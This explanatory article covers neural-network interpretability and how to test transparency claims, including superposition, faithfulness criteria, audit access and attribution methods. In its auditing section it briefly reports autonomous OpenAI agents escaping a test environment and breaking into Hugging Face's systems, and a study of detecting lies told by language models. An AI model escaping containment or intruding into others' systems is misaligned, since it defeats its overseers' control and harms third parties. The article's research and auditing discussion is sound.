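# Interpretability of deep neural networks and how to test claims of transparency

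## Why large neural networks are hard to understand

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights a little at a time, without anyone setting them by hand, until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Deep neural networks apply many layers of arithmetic in sequence, and they underlie today's chatbots, image classifiers and protein-structure predictors. Interpretability is the study of what these networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do.

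Large neural networks are hard to understand even though anyone who holds the weights can inspect the whole computation. They can read every weight, record every intermediate number, and repeat every multiplication. They can also switch off one part and run the network again on the same input. This is far more access than any neuroscientist has to a brain, yet it usually doesn't let them explain why the network gave one answer rather than another, except by pointing to the arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this gap to training, in which people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

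### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given the text "The capital of France is", a transformer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, for each token. This list is the first version of the token's hidden state. At this point, the hidden state for "is" contains nothing about France.

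Each layer then adds two things to it. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The model compares the hidden state at "is" with the hidden state at every earlier token, turns each comparison into a score, and adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted toward the ones with higher scores. This is how information about France can reach the position of "is". Each layer has several of these mechanisms, called attention heads, running in parallel.

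The second part is a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix of weights, applies a cutoff to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. In the original transformer, the cutoff is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers just after the cutoff are called activations, and each belongs to one neuron. So each neuron measures how well the hidden state matches one pattern and, if the match is good enough, adds another pattern.

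Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the hidden state after attention has made its addition. The final hidden state is therefore the original list plus everything that every layer added along the way. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which gives that token's logit. Suppose "Paris" gets a logit of 5, "Lyon" gets 3, and every other token gets a far lower one. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.88 for "Paris" and 0.12 for "Lyon". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.13 if that token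 is "Paris" and about 2.1 if it is "Lyon". Training calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights whose main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens.

That is a complete description of the procedure, but the arithmetic has no labels, so the description doesn't explain the result. We still don't know which numbers carry the "something about France" that arrived at the last position, which head put it there, or what would have happened if that head had not.

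### Learned, and too large to follow

A programmer designs an ordinary program and usually records the design in variable names and comments. A trained network has no such record because nobody designed the method it uses to make predictions. The loss depends only on how good the predictions are, so any method that predicts well gets a low loss, including methods no person would think of.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add and then subtract twelve. The network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms. Roughly, it turned each number into positions on circles and combined the angles with trigonometry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. The difficulty was that they did not know what they were looking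 for, rather than the size of the network.

Size adds to the difficulty. A model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for each token, and a person checking one per second would need about 250 years to check a single token. A computer can repeat the work almost instantly, but eight billion correct steps are too many for anyone to grasp as an explanation. Someone has to compress them, and doing that well requires knowing which steps belong together.

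Existing methods explain only small pieces of behavior. Barez and colleagues point out that most techniques for finding a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out some computation, explain the choice of a single token. A behavior that unfolds over many tokens, like a long argument or an attempt to mislead, is much harder to isolate. The same researchers also warn that an analysis can find one path that contributes to an output and miss others that contribute too. I would rank this second problem higher if the aim is to trust an explanation.

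### Spread out, dependent on context, able to compensate

Early work grouped a network's steps by its architectural parts, such as layers, attention heads and neurons, and Sharkey and colleagues review why the results were disappointing. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several kinds of thing, and some representations seem to span layers. Information can be spread across many neurons because the next matrix multiplication takes a weighted sum over the whole list of activations. It can pick up a pattern across a thousand entries as easily as a single entry, and training does not strongly favor keeping a piece of information in one place.

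*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a small network had to process more separate input signals than its 50 neurons. Each signal used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron helped process 10 to 12 signals. Ablating one neuron (setting its output to zero) would therefore disturb ten or more signals, but each signal would keep most of its neurons. This sharing depended on how training scored errors. Under ordinary squared error, the network processed half the signals and ignored the rest.

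*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that one group of nine neurons is responsible for the plural "-s" and another nine for the choice between "there is" and "there are". Each group is small enough for a person to inspect. But the plural is one of the simplest features of language, and even so the first group is spread across seven layers and the second across nine. The tests also used prompts on which the group had already proved necessary and sufficient, and the experimenters left a set of "always on" neurons running throughout.

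Even when a component's location is known, its function may change with the input. The model computes new attention scores for every input, a neuron contributes nothing when its input is below its cutoff, and the effect of its contribution depends on how later layers use the sum. Suppose a neuron adds a pattern for France. After "the capital of", this pattern raises the logit of "Paris", and after "the currency of", it raises the logit of "euro". Someone who studied only sentences about capitals would label the neuron a "Paris neuron", and all their measurements would support that label.

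Compensation is a worse problem because it can make ablation experiments misleading. For example, an early attention head might add 3 to the logit of "Paris", while a later neuron adds 3 only when the "Paris" pattern is missing from the hidden state. If an experimenter ablates the head, the neuron adds 3 instead, so the logit is still 3. The experimenter concludes that the head does nothing, even though it supplies the whole amount on every normal run. Researchers call this kind of self-repair the hydra effect, and Barez and colleagues list it among the reasons why finding a mechanism doesn't automatically give control over the behavior. Ablating both parts together would expose the backup, but a thousand components make almost half a million pairs, and compensation can involve more than two components.

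### Polysemanticity and superposition

Single neurons are hard to interpret partly because of polysemanticity, which means that one neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. For example, a well-known neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The most influential explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers propose as a meaningful unit.

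A small case from Shi and colleagues shows how this could work. Let two neurons store three features, A, B and C. Give each feature a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- A points along (1, 0)
- B points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- C points along (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and sums the products. It then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

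| Features present | Two neurons hold | Raw readings of A, B, C | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, the overlap between their directions produces false readings of −0.5 for the other two. The cutoff removes this interference, so two neurons can represent three features without error if the features appear one at a time. When A and B appear together, each is read at half its true strength, though a better readout could correct this. When all three appear, their directions cancel and the neurons have the same values as when no feature is present, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. The first neuron's activation also changes when any one of the three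 features appears alone, so someone who examined only that neuron would correctly call it polysemantic.

Training can settle on an arrangement that makes mistakes because the mistakes can be rare. In an even smaller case, two features share one number, which the first raises and the second lowers. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, the scheme fails only when both are present, and then it gets both wrong, so its expected error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other has an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, so sharing is fifty times better. Sharing is worse when $p$ is above 0.5.

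Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training does find such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Large networks have much more room for this, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But these were toy networks trained on made-up data, and the researchers write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

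If superposition does occur in large models, it makes the weights harder to interpret as well as the activations. In the three-feature example, a weight pattern in the next layer that picks up A also picks up B and C at minus half strength, whether or not those connections do anything useful. When studying a single input, a researcher can see which features are present and ignore the rest. A description of the whole model has to account for every connection, and many may be spurious. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the model in general.

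Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish the superposition hypothesis. Two neurons can represent two features without superposition. If the features' directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features at a strength of about 0.71, but the directions are still perpendicular, so reading along them recovers each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, and they add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes. The success of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that researchers train to separate features, doesn't settle the question either, because such methods can find readable features where there is no superposition.

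In 2026, superposition was still a disputed hypothesis about large language models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the adequacy of raw neurons as "unsettled". Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than learned features on interpretability measures, while Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as circuits built from features. This matters for testing claims of transparency because a neuron-by-neuron description will be systematically wrong if features overlap. If they mostly don't, many elaborate methods may address a problem that is only mild in real models.

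### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

Even a correct explanation of one network may not hold for another with the same score. Sharkey and colleagues mention that image models sometimes identify fish by the fingers of the angler holding them. Suppose every fish photo in a collection also shows fingers. One network could learn to recognize scales and fins while another learns to recognize fingers, and both would classify every picture correctly. Their loss would be the same, so which one training produces can depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. Telling them apart would require a photo without fingers, such as one of a fish in a river.

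Madsen and colleagues make the strong claim that models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their internals, and that two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations of the same input. They work at Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, so the claim favors their approach. But it rests on earlier research by others, and the fish case shows that it doesn't require unusual assumptions. It is less clear how far real networks diverge. According to Barez and colleagues, there is decent evidence that separately trained models learn similar algorithms, but weaker evidence that they learn the same internal representations, because the usual measures of similarity have proved fragile.

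Two networks can behave identically even though the numbers inside them differ. Elhage and colleagues describe how this can happen with word embeddings. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow are multiplied by its inverse, the two changes cancel. The model gives the same output on every input, but the individual embedding entries are different. A statement like "entry 217 means France" can therefore be true of one version and false of the other. This is less of a problem for neurons in an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing them in the same way would generally change the output. That makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

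### Secrecy is a separate problem

People also call a model opaque when its owner won't release it. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of the people affected, and opacity that comes from the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Disclosure deals with the first and education with the second. The preceding pages are about the third, which remains even when an expert has access to every file.

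Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, but public access doesn't make their neurons easier to interpret. Publishing the code shows how the layers are arranged, but the arrangement isn't what makes the networks hard to understand. Publishing the training data helps more because outsiders can look for misleading correlations, such as fingers appearing in photos of fish, but it still doesn't show which patterns the network learned.

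Secrecy makes the technical problem harder to work on. Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot record its hidden states or ablate its neurons, and so cannot check the owner's claims about them.

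## Turning a claim of transparency into statements that can be tested

Access to a model's weights doesn't help a tester much unless they know what the owner is claiming. "Fully transparent" has no standard meaning, and a model can be transparent in one sense and opaque in all the others. So the tester first asks which sense the owner means, then writes the claim as statements that an experiment could show to be false.

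### What "fully transparent" can mean

The weakest meaning is that anyone can download the weights, which is easy to check but leaves the technical opacity in place.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three more demanding meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could take an input and the weights and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent patients with high blood pressure. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will arrive at a single solution, but they have no such proof for deep networks. The paper distinguishes all three from post-hoc explanation, which can be useful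 without showing how a model works. For example, people explain their own decisions without describing what the brain did.

A simple model is not automatically transparent. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier version of Lipton's argument, describes a hypothetical linear model that predicts diabetes from a million inputs. If the evidence is spread across all of them, a list of the few largest contributions doesn't fairly describe the prediction. Clearly labelled weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight of flu vaccination in predicting flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age.

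The meanings of the terms have also changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's framework but uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose calculation from input to output can be inspected. Every transformer with public weights arguably meets that definition, although none meets Lipton's.

For large language models, transparency can also mean traceability or a complete account of the computation. A model is traceable if its owner can name the inputs, concepts or training examples behind any given output. Madsen and colleagues claim specified kinds of traceability for Steerling-8B and explicitly say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Finding an attention head in it that nobody can explain would therefore not refute their claim.

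### Faithful or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge relies on one to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

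Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random nouns and verbs, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though no highlight has anything to do with the model's reasoning. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests should not use people's ratings of explanations, because people who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They make no exception for models designed to be interpretable, whose interpretability they call "a claim until proven otherwise."

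Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured how much an explanation's fluency and faithfulness can differ. They had a language model explain the decisions of three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. To score faithfulness, a second language model used each explanation to predict what the program would do in an altered game state, and the researchers ran the program to check. The first model's explanations averaged 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. Asking the model to reflect on its draft raised faithfulness to 0.18. Faithfulness reached 0.46 when the system split each draft into separate claims and tested the doubtful ones on the program itself. To test the claim that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, for instance, the system can remove the iron from the game state and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. Each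 explanation faced tests derived from its own content, so the 0.46 is not the share of true statements, but the gap between fluency and faithfulness is too large for that to matter much.

A claim about a whole architecture can be tested the same way. The tester breaks it into statements, each implying a result that the model might fail to produce. These statements need numbers because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, every explanation simplifies, and someone can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs.

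### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues offer the most detailed set of such statements for a language model. They define a model as inherently interpretable only with respect to a kind of attribution, a set of permitted interventions, a description of each concept, a tolerance $\xi$ and a coverage threshold $\zeta$. Each concept consists of a variable that the model computes with and a "semantic card" that gives the human reader a label, a one-sentence description and some typical words. The training procedure must produce models that meet five conditions.

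Nativeness requires the variables in the explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. Suppose a separate classifier predicts the label "sports" from the hidden state with perfect accuracy, but nothing in the model uses its prediction. Deleting the classifier would leave every output unchanged, so an explanation based on its prediction fails this condition.

Agreement requires the explanation to predict what an intervention will do before anyone runs it. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of token $y$ and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the explanation implies, then

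$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

Suppose the explanation attributes 2.0 of the logit of "goal" to "sports". This implies that switching "sports" off will lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by 1.9, the error is 0.1. If it falls by only 0.3 because another part of the model compensates, the error is 1.7. With a tolerance of 0.2, the explanation passes in the first case and fails in the second.

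A test is valid only if its interventions put the model in states that its training covered. If a tester removes a word by replacing it with a row of zeros, the output may change a lot just because the model was never trained on such an input. Steerling-8B was trained on text with masked words, so masking a word gives it a kind of input that its training covered. Edits to concepts must stay within the range of values that the model normally produces.

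Interpretation requires each card to describe its variable accurately. Madsen and colleagues give an example of concept leakage in which a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation can still predict the effect of every edit, so nativeness, agreement and validity all hold. But a reader who sees "sports" cannot tell that gender influenced the output.

Coverage requires that the variables account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction and that the owner report the residual. For example, if concepts contribute 0.4 to a logit of 5 and the residual contributes 4.6, the contributions add up exactly, but the concepts account for only 8% of the logit.

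Some of these conditions can hold by design. If concept contributions add up to the logit, as in an additive concept bottleneck, agreement is exact for edits to those contributions. Testing such edits then mostly checks for software bugs, and the claim depends much more on interpretation and coverage. A model with a concept layer near its output could also meet all five conditions even if nobody understands how the earlier layers compute the concept scores.

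### Why tests of the same explanation disagree

Even with the conditions written out, the tester must choose how to score an explanation, and reasonable choices can give opposite verdicts. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a small example in which a different explanation of the same output scores best under each of three common criteria.

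Their model gives a score of 20 when four features, here called A, B, C and D, are all present. Removing one of them alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Each explanation assigns credit to the four features:

| Credit to A, B, C, D | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
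| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here is the average squared difference between a feature's credit and the drop in score from removing that feature alone. Sufficiency is how much of the score disappears when only the top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is how much disappears when those two are removed. The rankings differ because the features interact. A has the largest effect by itself, but keeping only A and B gives a score of just 1, while keeping only C and D gives 6.

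The criteria disagree in this example, even without measurement error, because a list of credits can be read as several different claims: that removing a feature will have a certain effect, that the top features are enough, or that the model depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to what the explanation is supposed to claim, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. More broadly, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

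The choice can affect people directly. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. To choose those reasons, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed taking the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and dividing it among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilization add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Dividing the joint effect equally gives history and utilization 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

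Measuring each factor's effect alone doesn't solve this. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation can justify some choices and leave others open.

A tester therefore has to fix the criterion, the set of comparisons and the tolerance before anyone sees results. Otherwise the developer of any explanation in the table could truthfully report that it came first. The plan should also state how results will be combined. If 99 edits have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 5, the average error is about 0.06, which is within a tolerance of 0.1, but the largest error is far outside it. Fixing the criterion early doesn't make it a good one, so the owner should also agree beforehand that it matches the claim.

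### What the tester needs from the owner

Auditors usually distinguish levels of access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, white-box access adds weights, activations and architecture, and outside-the-box access covers things like training data, source code and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. A full test of a transparency claim needs it, or at least random samples of it:

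| If the owner withholds | The tester can't check |
|---|---|
| Weights, or permission to edit activations | Nativeness, agreement for concepts, and coverage, except by trusting the owner's figures |
| Code | Whether the explanation tool and the public model run the same calculation |
| Training data or random samples | Validity, and any claim that traces an output to training examples |
| Concept labels and cards | Interpretation, and how much of the coverage comes from named concepts |
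| Checkpoints | Whether the training method produced the transparency, or one lucky run did |
| Freedom to publish | Nothing in private, but the public can't distinguish a pass from a suppressed failure |

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, matter here because Guide Labs' definition concerns what a training procedure produces, and one good model is weak evidence for that. The most useful checkpoints would come from a run with different random starting weights and a run without the interpretability training.

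Model owners may offer auditors more queries instead of internal access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors to test when this substitute works. Extra queries and larger auditor networks helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, which makes sense because that difference can be measured from the outputs. In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had replaced the model's response with its response to a different input. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it had.

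Their third task was detecting lies by four large language models. The score is the probability that an auditor ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden states, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and hidden states from one layer. But full access did not make them reliable on new kinds of lies. Using all the available data, they averaged 0.67 on these, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had trained on.

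None of these tasks tested transparency, but a claim about concepts inside a model seems closest to the substitution task, because networks with different mechanisms can give the same outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) adds that readers can't interpret auditors' results without knowing what access the auditors had.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers decide how much access outsiders get, and that it is often limited to a public interface. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires them to give evaluation teams training data "as appropriate", according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which leaves much open to negotiation. Goyal and colleagues describe an example of such limits. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into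 the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Fixing the questions in advance is good practice when the tester chooses them, but here it also limited what the researchers could investigate.

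The right to publish is also in dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over publication, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR, an independent evaluation group, nearly the same internal access as its own risk team. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR evaluators' risk analysis. Trade secrets are an especially difficult problem for transparency tests because the internal details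 a company wants to protect may be the evidence required for the test.

### One claim rewritten as five statements

Suppose an invented company says of its language model that "every output can be traced to human concepts". It supplies 5,000 named concepts with cards, and a tool that splits each output token's logit into concept contributions and a residual. A tester draws 2,000 passages at random from sources that the company didn't choose, and records the next token the model produces for each. Before running anything else, the tester writes down five statements:

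1. **Nativeness:** In at least 99 percent of passages, setting the largest contributing concept to zero inside the running model changes the token's logit by more than 0.001.
2. **Agreement:** In at least 95 percent of passages, the tool predicts the effect of switching off its three largest concepts together to within 0.1 of a logit.
3. **Validity:** At least 99 percent of these edits keep every concept within the middle 99 percent of its values on 100,000 random training passages.
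4. **Interpretation:** For 200 concepts drawn at random, readers who see only the card sort new passages into strong and weak activations with at least 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent.
5. **Coverage:** In at least 90 percent of passages, named concepts supply at least 80 percent of the total contribution to the logit, ignoring plus and minus signs and counting the residual in the total.

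The pass marks are judgment calls, but the tester can give reasons for them. An error of 0.1 in a token's logit puts its odds against any other token off by about 10 percent, which is probably tolerable for someone who wants to know the main reasons for an output. With 2,000 passages, a 95 percent pass rate would vary by chance by about one percentage point either way.

The formula for coverage matters as much as the pass mark, because the same output can pass under one formula and fail under another. Suppose named concepts contribute +6 and −5 to a logit and the residual contributes +1. If signs are ignored, the concepts supply 11 of 12 units, or 92 percent. If net contributions are used, they supply 1 of 2, or 50 percent.

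In the interpretation test, human readers make predictions from the card instead of rating the explanation, and the tester checks their predictions against the model's recorded activations. This test would still miss the "sports" variable that also encodes gender, because readers could sort the sports passages correctly anyway. So the tester adds a condition to the fourth statement, using pairs of passages that differ only in the athlete's gender. A rule that guesses the gender from the concept's value must be right no more than 55 percent of the time. The tester has to list such hidden attributes in advance and won't notice leakage of any that are missing from the list.

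Suppose the model passes everything except interpretation, where readers reach 71 percent. The claim fails, because the five results should not be averaged, which would let exact arithmetic make up for misleading labels. The company could still say that its tool traces outputs to variables the model uses, but not that those variables are the concepts named on the cards. Even a pass on all five statements would not justify the word "every", since the coverage statement allows one passage in ten to fall short. If the company rewrites its cards and asks for another test, the tester should draw new concepts and new passages, so that the company can't pass by fixing only the cards that failed.

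## Tracing an output to inputs and internal states

The invented company could split its logits into concept contributions because it had built its model that way. Most models aren't built that way, so researchers use general methods that work on almost any network. Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Probes examine hidden states, and activation patching alters them. Anyone can read a model's written reasoning without special tools.

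### Credit to parts of the input

Input attribution is meant to show which parts of the input affected an output, and by how much. The cheapest version uses the gradient, which is the slope of the logit with respect to each input value:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial x_i}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes every slope. A language model's input values are the entries of each token's embedding (its initial list of numbers), so researchers combine a token's few thousand slopes into one score.

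A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, but readers usually want to know the effect of a large one, such as removing a word. Suppose a spam filter's score rises steadily by 1 as the number of exclamation marks goes from zero to one, then stays flat. For a message with three, the gradient is zero, so the exclamation marks get no credit, although removing them all would lower the score by 1. Madsen and colleagues point out that a gradient can approximate the effect of removal only if the model is close to linear over that change, and that ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

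Integrated gradients get around flat regions by averaging the slope along a straight path. The path runs from a baseline $x'$, an input chosen to represent absence, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero exclamation marks, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct credit of 1. With a baseline of two exclamation marks, the slope is 0 along the whole path, so the credit is 0. This is also correct, because going from two to three doesn't change the output. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so they mean little without the baseline. An input value that equals its baseline gets zero credit however the model uses it.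 For example, if the baseline is a black image, black pixels never get credit, even when the model has recognized a dark shape.

Removal methods skip the slopes and run the model again with part of the input missing:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

This measures a real effect, but removing one input at a time gives no credit to either of two inputs when each is sufficient by itself, as in the credit-score example. SHAP, a popular family of methods, estimates Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a payout among players. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in set $S$ are present, the credit for input $i$ out of $n$ is

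$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one by one. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so SHAP usually relies on sampling or computational shortcuts.

The averaging loses information. Suppose "awful" and "terrible" each lower a review's score by 4, and using both lowers it no further. When both appear, each gets a credit of −2. Two other words that lower the score by 4 only when they appear together also get −2 each. The explanations are identical, even though deleting one word changes nothing in the first review and removes the whole effect in the second.

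### What counts as absent

Both SHAP and simple removal have to replace a missing input with something, such as zeros, a random token or a blurred patch. The output may then change only because the replacement is unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, showed that the method of removing pixels can change which classifier's heatmaps score best. They trained four image classifiers to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and produced heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision. To score a heatmap, they removed its highest-ranked pixels step by step and tracked the classifier's confidence. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score means confidence fell sooner. When they set removed pixels to zero, one classifier's heatmaps scored 0.211 and the other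 three scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. In these images black marks the area outside the wafer, so zeroing pixels presumably made wafers with holes in them, unlike anything in the training data. Blurring is also imperfect because it can leave traces of the defect behind.

Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so the mask is a familiar input. But this training also teaches the model to predict the hidden words, so it treats a masked word as unknown rather than absent. For example, if "France" is masked in "The Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France, which is", a model could probably infer it from "Eiffel Tower". Masking "France" might then barely change the output, even if the model relies on the word whenever it is visible.

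### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states, to find out whether they contain some piece of information. To look for grammatical number, for example, the researcher records the hidden state $h$ for a few thousand sentences, labels each subject singular or plural, and fits

$$p(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new sentences, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

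A probe can detect information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. For example, a hidden state might have two entries, one for whether the subject is plural and one for whether the text is French. If every later layer multiplies the second entry by zero, a probe for French could be right every time, yet changing that entry would never affect the output. Real models can easily contain such unused information, because the residual stream carries a token's original embedding forward unless some layer cancels it. Madsen and colleagues cite a study in which probes detected features that the embeddings contained but the model did not use.

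A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, which researchers can test with a control task. They give every word a random label, so that "cat" is always 1 and "run" always 0, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can only succeed by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Scores of 95 percent on the real task and 90 percent on the random one are weak evidence about the model, while scores of 93 and 60 are much better evidence. Madsen and colleagues also mention probes that did well on randomized embeddings, which is a reason to run controls on a model with random weights. But a control task can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

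To get at use, the researcher can erase what the probe found and let the model continue. For a linear probe, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

which leaves nothing along the probe's direction. A second probe may still find the information elsewhere, so the researcher repeats the edit until no linear probe beats guessing, then runs the remaining layers. This is amnesic probing. If the model now gets its verbs wrong, and erasing the same number of random directions does much less harm, it probably relied on something the edit erased.

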